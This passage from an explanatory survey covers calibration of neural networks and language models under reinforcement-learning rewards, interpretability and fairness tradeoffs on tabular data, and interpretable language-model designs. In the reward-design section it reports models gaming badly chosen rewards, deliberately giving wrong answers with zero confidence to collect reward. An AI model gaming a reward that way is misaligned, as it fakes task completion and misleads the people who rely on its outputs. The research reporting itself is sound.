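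In one training run, the loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. A stronger penalty on large parameters kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was highest. A developer who used the network's raw probabilities therefore had to trade accuracy against calibration. But temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration on most datasets without changing any top answers, so the developer could keep the lower error and still get better-calibrated probabilities.

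### Newer networks and the generalisation gap

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the most accurate families were now among the best calibrated. One was the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. These families were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so their advantage didn't come only from a better overall level of confidence.

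Within most families, larger models were still more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. But at any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of updated residual networks, and changing BiT's size could not close the gap. A change of architecture could therefore improve on the tradeoff seen within a single family. On images that differed from the training data, such as blurred photographs, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones.

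The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and worse calibrated. The researchers suspected that architecture mattered most, but the families differed in too many ways to prove it.

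Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offered an explanation that covers both generations. They found that networks are usually well calibrated on their own training data, whatever their architecture. They also found that

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

The right-hand side is the generalisation gap. If the training ECE is close to zero, the test ECE can't be much larger than this gap. Both findings are patterns observed in experiments, and Carrell and colleagues note that neither holds in every case.

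A vision transformer trained to tell cars from trucks illustrated the pattern. It learned from 10,000 images and saw each one 100 times. Early in training, its test error was above 20%, but its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images. Later, it fitted the training images almost perfectly and became overconfident, and its test ECE rose nearly to its test error. A network that received new images throughout training stayed well calibrated.

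The networks of Guo and colleagues fitted nearly all their training images but got over a quarter of test images wrong, and this gap between training and test accuracy allowed large miscalibration. More data can narrow the gap and so improve both accuracy and calibration. But the gap only sets an upper limit on the ECE, so narrowing it need not lower the ECE. This may be why more pretraining data made so little difference to BiT's calibration.

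### Rewards that ignore confidence

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The loss for this task is a proper scoring rule, and the model sees most of the text only a few times, so both the theory and Carrell and colleagues' findings suggest good calibration. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, which makes the model's highly rewarded answers more likely. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after this later stage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites that report and several other studies as evidence that this pattern is general.

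In tasks with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. This reward favours guessing over "I don't know", as do benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward also doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it doesn't discourage confident errors.

The 0/1 reward also distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A calibrated model that draws its answers in these proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%. But the calibrated model is also right 60% of the time if the developer always takes its more likely answer. Accuracy and calibration conflict here only because the same probabilities both express the model's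 confidence and determine which answer it draws.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with the 0/1 reward. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Other rewards may damage calibration less. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Despite the title, ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The experiment was small, with 750 training steps and 1,000 test questions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

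### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include confidence. Their method, RLCR, asks the model to reason, give an answer, assess its own uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one,

reward = a − (q − a)²

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to

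p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so a model that maximises the reward is calibrated and loses no accuracy. Damani and colleagues proved the same for other bounded proper scoring rules, provided the reward for being right is large enough.

That condition matters because a model rewarded on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, identified which rewards avoid this problem, then tested several on a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions in three datasets.

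| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (0/1) | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| 0/1 plus Brier term | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| 0/1 plus doubled Brier term | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a doubled Brier term, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of answering correctly. This is negative when p is below one half, so on questions the model usually fails, it earns more by giving up with zero confidence, for a reward of zero. The model did this on DeepMath and to some extent on HotpotQA-Modified, but not on BigMath. These accuracy losses come from a badly chosen reward, since under RLCR's weighting giving up never earns more than an honest attempt.

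Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
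| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 0/1 reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and raised it by 2.3 points on other datasets. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was slightly better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training made the model forget other skills.

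RLCR also used more computation, averaging 249 tokens per HotpotQA response compared with 92 under the 0/1 reward. Leaving out the written analysis of uncertainty cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Calibration was still poor on unfamiliar data, where the ECE was 0.21, an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

### Accuracy losses in later tests

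Later experiments found larger losses. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems with the 0/1 reward, RLCR and their own method. RL-ARC asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy: 0/1 reward | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: RL-ARC | ECE: 0/1 reward | ECE: RLCR | ECE: RL-ARC |
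|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-8B, trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

RLCR lost 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 points of accuracy on mathematics. On other kinds of question, it was more accurate than the 0/1 reward for two of the three models. The 7.4-point loss is less likely to be due to chance, but the smallest differences may be. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared six calibration rewards for models that act over several steps, and found that repeated runs with the same reward varied about as much as runs with different rewards.

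The most direct evidence against RLCR comes from a longer training run in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which used RLCR to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 1,000 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME problems peaked at around step 400 and then declined, while its Brier score generally kept improving. The combined reward on a separate set of problems was highest at step 800, so a developer who used it to choose when to stop would have stopped about 400 steps after accuracy on AIME peaked. The result comes from a single model, in a paper that proposes a rival method.

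The formula for the expected reward suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a calibrated model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. Its accuracy is 50%, and its average reward is 0.5² = 0.25. If the chances change to 90% and 0%, accuracy falls to 45%, but the average reward rises to 0.405 and the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.045. A model with a 90% chance on both questions would do better still, so the theorem holds. But a model that can't improve on both questions at once may gain reward by getting better at one and worse at the other.

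RLCR also gives little reward for early progress on hard questions. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of success from 5% to 6% adds 0.0011 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 under the 0/1 reward. Arora and colleagues did not test whether either effect caused the decline.

### Conflicts between goals and conflicts during training

Two goals may conflict because no model can achieve both, or they may conflict only during training, when steps towards one lead away from the other even though some model achieves both. The evidence on calibration points to the second kind. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, adding a second model to estimate confidence reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.07 without changing any answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) notes that temperature scaling also works well on language models, although it requires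 labelled examples.

Ma and colleagues proved that accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. They assumed that a model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A training step that makes right answers more common then also raises average confidence. An overconfident model needs lower confidence to become calibrated, so the best step for accuracy and the best step for calibration point in partly opposite directions. This result applies to single steps from an overconfident model and doesn't limit what training can eventually achieve.

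To fix this, they separated the two kinds of update. The reward for a right answer changes only how the model produces its reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it produces its stated confidence. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way matched the accuracy of training with the 0/1 reward and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Tan and colleagues object that this calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule, so a model that maximizes it need not be calibrated.

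Training can also fail because the model never tries the right behaviour. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning can learn only from the confidence values a model actually produces. If a model almost never states 30%, training has little chance to reinforce that answer, even when it would get a higher reward. A small model that Arora and colleagues trained with RLCR ended up using only the values 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

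Arora and colleagues found a similar failure when they rewarded abstention directly, with 1 for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. A model that is right 10% of the time earns an average of 0.1 from answering and 0.4 from abstaining, so it quickly learns to abstain. Once it almost always abstains, it rarely produces a right answer, and they proved that the training signal shrinks towards zero. Their small model got stuck abstaining on every training problem, although it could solve some of them.

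They avoided the trap by keeping the same order of preference but changing the quantity that training maximises. With c between 0 and 1 setting the degree of caution, it became

(1 − c) · ln(probability of a right answer) + c · ln(probability of no error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers become rare, so there is still an incentive to solve problems. With c = 0.4, the same small model solved 21% of its training problems and abstained on 58%.

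On AIME, more caution still meant slightly fewer right answers. Compared with the setting that gave no credit for abstaining, the most cautious setting of the 4-billion-parameter model reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts, but also lowered right answers by 3.1 percentage points. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a moderate reward for stopping safely both raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced fatal errors from 17.0% to 6.0%.

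## Interpretable and fair models compared with unconstrained ones on tabular data

Requiring a model to be interpretable or fair rules out some models, possibly including the most accurate one, whereas temperature scaling improves calibration without changing a model's answers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, presented the loss of accuracy from interpretability as a general pattern when it announced a programme on explainable AI. A chart in the announcement places types of model along a smooth curve on which accuracy falls as explainability rises.

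Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that the chart was not based on any data. Its axes have no units, and Rudin doubted that any fair experiment would produce such a curve. For example, one would learn little about interpretable models in general by comparing a 1984 decision tree method with a 2018 neural network.

Rudin argued that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is often absent for tabular data, where each column has a natural meaning, such as a person's age. Three short rules based on age and past crimes predicted whether defendants would be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A complicated tool can also lose accuracy when staff enter data wrongly. If they enter 1% of the factors wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. In a project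 to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. With models it could understand, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

These examples refute the idea that interpretability always reduces accuracy, but most come from Rudin's own fields of work and don't show how often it does. Rudin also accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, and that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, though Rudin had not yet come across such a task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, but even a small remaining gap may matter to a bank with millions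 of customers.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is within some tolerance of the lowest, gives a reason to expect that a simple, accurate model exists. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 125 for each combination of three yes-or-no facts.

| Missed a payment | High debt | Defaults among 125 in the same job | Defaults among 125 in a new job |
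|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20 | 30 |
| no | yes | 65 | 60 |
| yes | no | 61 | 64 |
| yes | yes | 95 | 105 |

There are eight kinds of borrower and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The most accurate rule predicts default for the four kinds in which more than half defaulted. It is right for 658 borrowers, or 65.8%, but it uses all three facts and is awkward to state. About half of each of the four kinds in the two middle rows defaulted, so changing the prediction for one of them reduces the number of correct predictions by at most five. The 16 rules that differ only in these four predictions are all at least 64.2% accurate, and no other rule exceeds 59.3%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, these 16 rules are the Rashomon set.

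Two of the rules use a single fact each. One predicts default for everyone who missed a payment, the other for everyone with high debt, and each is right 65.0% of the time. The bank can therefore use a very simple rule and lose 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

It may also be able to choose a fairer one. Suppose the borrowers come from two groups of 500. High debt is equally common in both, but 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have missed a payment. The payment rule would reject 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The debt rule is just as accurate and would reject half of each group.

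With 20 kinds of borrower that are close to toss-ups, there would be over a million nearly equal rules. Having more of them makes it more likely that at least one is simple or fair. If one model in 1,000 is nearly the best, and 5,000 simple models are like random draws from the whole collection, the chance that none of them is nearly the best is 0.7%. Real simple models are not random draws, though, so this is a reason to search for a good one but doesn't prove that one exists. The argument also relies on outcomes being uncertain. If almost everyone or almost no one in each kind defaulted, changing the prediction for any kind would reduce the number of correct predictions by about 125, and no other rule would be nearly as good as the best one.

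### When a constraint helps or hurts

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoided having to define interpretability. They assumed only that someone has decided, without looking at the training data, which models count as interpretable. For the model that fits the training data best,

error on new cases = lowest error of any model allowed + estimation error

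Estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model using a limited sample. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't reduce the error of the best available model, but it often reduces estimation error, because fewer models are available to fit chance patterns in the data. In standard theory, an upper bound on estimation error scales roughly as √(C/m), where m is the number of examples and C measures how flexible the allowed models are.

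Suppose the best interpretable model has an error of 12% and the best model of any kind 10%. Let C be 4 for the interpretable models and 100 for all models, and suppose estimation error equals √(C/m).

| Examples | Error with interpretable models only | Error with all models |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% + 2% = 14% | 10% + 10% = 20% |
| 160,000 | 12% + 0.5% = 12.5% | 10% + 2.5% = 12.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% + 0.2% = 12.2% | 10% + 1% = 11% |

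Requiring a model to be interpretable helps when data are scarce, makes no difference at 160,000 examples and hurts beyond that. Published reports of losses and of gains from interpretability can therefore both be correct. The constraint would not hurt, even with unlimited data, if the best interpretable model were as good as the best model overall.

In this example, more data increase the accuracy lost to the constraint, whereas they usually reduce the accuracy lost to privacy or robustness. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the experiments on double descent showed that very large models often predict new cases much better than such limits imply. A developer therefore can't use the formula to find the break-even point.

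An interpretable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Even when such a rule fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can always find one that works about as well, unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. An efficient algorithm exists if the answer can take a longer form, a list of conditions that each require at least one of three things to be true. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 64,000 possible conditions of this kind, so the result may be accurate but hard to read.

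### A benchmark of interpretable models

Billa compared 16 interpretable methods in January 2026, nine on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity (regression) and seven on 79 where it was to choose between two classes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did best overall. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and from some pairs of features:

prediction = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

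A loan officer can plot each fᵢ as a curve and see, for example, how much the predicted risk rises between ages 30 and 40. For classification, the model converts the sum into a probability.

In regression, the EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation. The difference in accuracy between the EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. Linear models did worst. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. Symbolic regression did relatively worse as datasets grew, apparently because its selection rule kept the equations very short. This fits the analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues, in which a strict limit on complexity reduces accuracy more when data are plentiful.

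An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method, which builds a tree one split at a time. The resulting trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The EBM and other flexible methods took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the simplest methods.

Billa's benchmark contains no opaque models, so it shows which interpretable method to choose but not how much accuracy interpretability costs.

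### Boosted trees and foundation models

TabArena, a public leaderboard that began in 2025, includes both interpretable and unconstrained models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 99 entries on 51 datasets. The strongest entries are now tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. They make predictions for a new table by reading its labelled rows, without further training.

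The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing two methods at a time on each dataset. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. A method that leads another by 400 points has odds of about ten to one of beating it on a dataset. The table's last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's, on average. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, and LightGBM is a program for boosted trees. The LightGBM, EBM and linear entries are each a blend of several tuned models.

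| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression | Error reduction with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

The ratings imply that LightGBM beats the EBM on about 71% of datasets and that Kumo-Tabular beats it on about 98%. Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. The last column suggests the EBM's errors are only slightly larger than LightGBM's. The EBM also beats the random forest, an opaque model that averages many trees. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a blend, has a rating of 1,220.

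Rudin's claim that there is little difference between algorithms was more plausible before foundation models improved. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, the leading entry was only 37 points ahead of LightGBM, but the lead is now 547 points. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points. This gap is the performance lost by choosing an interpretable model with current methods, and a better interpretable method could reduce it.

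Another additive model, from *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), came closer to boosted trees. Tested on 300 datasets without tuning its settings, it ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in both two-class and many-class problems. But it uses every pair of features, so a table with 30 features requires 30 curves and 435 two-dimensional plots, which few people could follow in full.

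The same additive model did better than LightGBM when the test data differed from the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues took 22 regression datasets and removed from each a region chosen to be hard to predict. They trained both models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed region. On average, R² (the share of variation that a model explains, where 1 is perfect) fell by 0.25 less for the additive model than for LightGBM. Two datasets account for much of this average, and the median advantage was 0.12, but the additive model had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22. A constraint that lowers accuracy on familiar data can therefore raise it on data that differs from it, as with the X-ray model and the hospital scanner.

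### Differences between datasets

The gap between simple and opaque models varies widely between tasks, which averages don't show. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared both kinds of model on seven datasets using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. On a set of 1,000 credit records, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree was 1.5 points behind XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. The gap was 9.8 points on Covertype, which has 581,012 records of forest land, and 19.0 points on recordings of hand gestures. Dataset size can't fully explain these differences, since the gesture dataset has the largest gap of the three but fewer than 10,000 examples.

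Elhadri and colleagues built a neural network that adds up learned features and describes them with short rules. It nearly matched XGBoost on a gesture dataset, at 63.4% against 63.8%, but was 6.4 points behind on Covertype. They call it fully interpretable, but a typical Covertype prediction uses 115 features, and the rules describe only some of the cases that activate each one. Whether the network closes the gap with unconstrained models depends on how strictly one defines interpretability.

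In one medical screening task, an interpretable model performed almost as well as an unconstrained one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM and 0.8440 for TabICL, a tabular foundation model. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Survey answers leave much uncertainty about who has heart disease, and the Rashomon argument implies that many models will perform almost equally well on such problems.

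### Fairer choices in public programmes

The theorems on fairness do not establish how much accuracy a developer loses by adopting a single definition of fairness. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured this loss in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety programmes, where models helped decide who should get a limited number of places. In each area, reducing the disparities between groups had a negligible effect on accuracy.

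For example, suppose a city has 100 places in a housing programme and gives them to the households that a model ranks as most at risk. To balance two groups, the city replaces ten households just above the cutoff, each with a 50% chance of needing help, with ten just below it, each with a 48% chance. The expected number of places that go to households in need falls by only 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If the city had to choose replacements with a 30% chance to balance the groups, that number would fall by 2.

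In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), accuracy stayed fairly stable under mild or moderate pressure on models to be fair, and fell visibly under stronger pressure. The size of the loss and the point at which it began varied with the dataset and the definition of fairness.

The public-policy findings may not apply to other kinds of decision. A programme with limited places needs only a good list of people to help, while a court or a lender has to decide every case. The findings may also depend on the measure of fairness used, because closing one gap between groups can leave another open. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, finds that researchers test most fairness methods on the same three datasets, about income, reoffending and credit. The credit dataset has only 1,000 records, and results on it are erratic.

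### Biased labels

A fairer model can look less accurate because the labels are wrong. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 300 people in each group need medical care. The records show all 300 in the first group but only 200 in the second, because the other 100 never saw a doctor.

| Model | People identified in each group | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
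| Reproduces the records | 300 and 200 | 100% | 95% |
| Identifies everyone in need | 300 and 300 | 95% | 100% |

A developer who measures accuracy against the records would conclude that equal treatment lowers accuracy by five points. Measured against true need, equal treatment raises accuracy by five points, so there is no tradeoff. But the developer can't tell from the records alone that they are biased, because they would look the same if only 200 people in the second group needed care. The developer needs other evidence, such as medical exams from a survey that includes people who haven't seen a doctor.

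*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites earlier work that improved both fairness and accuracy by correcting for bias in the data or collecting more data. According to the paper, a tradeoff must occur when the most accurate model makes more errors for one group and nobody can reduce those errors. The only way to equalise the error rates is then to make predictions worse for the other group. Better data about the first group can remove the tradeoff, if such data exist.

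### Larger losses in newer tests

Newer tests have found considerable losses in accuracy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) examined methods that adjust a model's decisions after training. It measured the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a favourable decision. On the FairGround dataset, the adjustment cut this difference by 96% to 97% for three models. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for boosted trees, 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for a random forest.

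The random forest shows that a model can become much fairer without losing much accuracy. Accuracy fell by 7.1 to 13.3 points on a medical dataset, but by at most 3.5 points on the COMPAS data and a collection based on US census records. In one case, the fairness adjustment lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and widened the difference between groups. Part of these losses is unrelated to fairness, because the adjustment also changed the objective the models used to make decisions.

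How much accuracy a fair model appears to lose also depends on the model it is compared with, as it did for robust image classifiers. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trained a foundation model with fairness as one of its goals. Compared with TabPFN v2.5, a leading foundation model, one version scored 32% to 36% lower on three measures of unfairness and was 5.3% less accurate. It was only 2% less accurate than XGBoost, and it was 0.1% more accurate and 27% to 31% fairer than logistic regression. A bank that now uses logistic regression could therefore improve both accuracy and fairness by switching to the fair model, though the best unconstrained model would be more accurate.

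## Experiments on language models built to be understood

Rudin's argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy often holds on tabular data, but language models are harder to simplify. They have millions or billions of weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing between a network's units, and each weight may affect many unrelated predictions. Researchers have tried removing most of the weights or routing every prediction through a layer of named concepts. Others study the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which people can read without special tools.

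### Setting most weights to zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The models were transformers, the standard design. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one idea over many units.

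To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they froze as many units as they could at their average values while keeping the loss at a target of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They called the remaining units and connections a circuit and counted the connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well.

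The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, a component that copies information between positions in the text uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. Freezing a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

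In a second circuit, the model averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text to determine how many brackets should close a list. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights improved on both measures, so the tradeoff depends partly on model size. More training data improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

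Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so most of their operations on a sparse model are multiplications by zero. The H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the inefficiency, but they argue that even specialised chips could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Their argument concerns hardware and one kind of sparsity, and it doesn't rule out other interpretable designs.

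They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one, training the sparse model together with converters that translate between the two networks' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. This approach avoids the computation needed to run a sparse model, but the explanation is a separate approximation of the dense model.

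### Explaining single weights

A small circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but it may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short description of when each weight matters across all kinds of text a model was trained on. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places in a short piece of code.

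They then tested each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied. For a description to pass, restoring the weight there had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text. The strictest test required a description to work reliably across ten new samples of text.

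| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. In that comparison, sparsity raised the strict pass rate about sixfold. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no description that passed. Weights with large effects passed more often, at about a quarter in the sparse models. A passing description explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

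### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, reports a much smaller tradeoff. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens and can fill in several at once instead of always writing from left to right.

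An ordinary transformer summarises the text at each position as a list of numbers, then compares this list with a stored list for every possible token to give each token a score. Steerling-8B first rebuilds the summary as a sum:

summary = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + r

Each Kᵢ is a list of numbers that represents one of 33,732 named concepts, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the concept is present. The Uⱼ and uⱼ do the same for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without names. The remainder r holds whatever the concepts miss. If W is the stored list for a token,

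token's score = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W) + r·W

The score is therefore an exact sum of contributions. Suppose the concept "medicine" is present at strength 0.9 and Kᵢ·W is 2 for the token "dose". The concept then adds 1.8 to the score of "dose", which multiplies its odds by about six relative to a token the concept doesn't affect. A developer can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

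To train this layer, the company built a library of concepts with the help of language models and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. In a small study of 34 concepts, people rated how well each concept's name fitted words typical of it. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

In the finished base model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could explain in words. Removing the remainder r would raise the share to 100%, but the team kept r because the model lost too much capability without it. The design therefore still has a tradeoff between capability and complete attribution to concepts.

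### Whether the cost grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models at several sizes, with and without the concept layer. They fitted a power law, loss = a·C^α, to the lowest loss achieved at each compute budget C. A more negative α means extra computation reduces the loss faster.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
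| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

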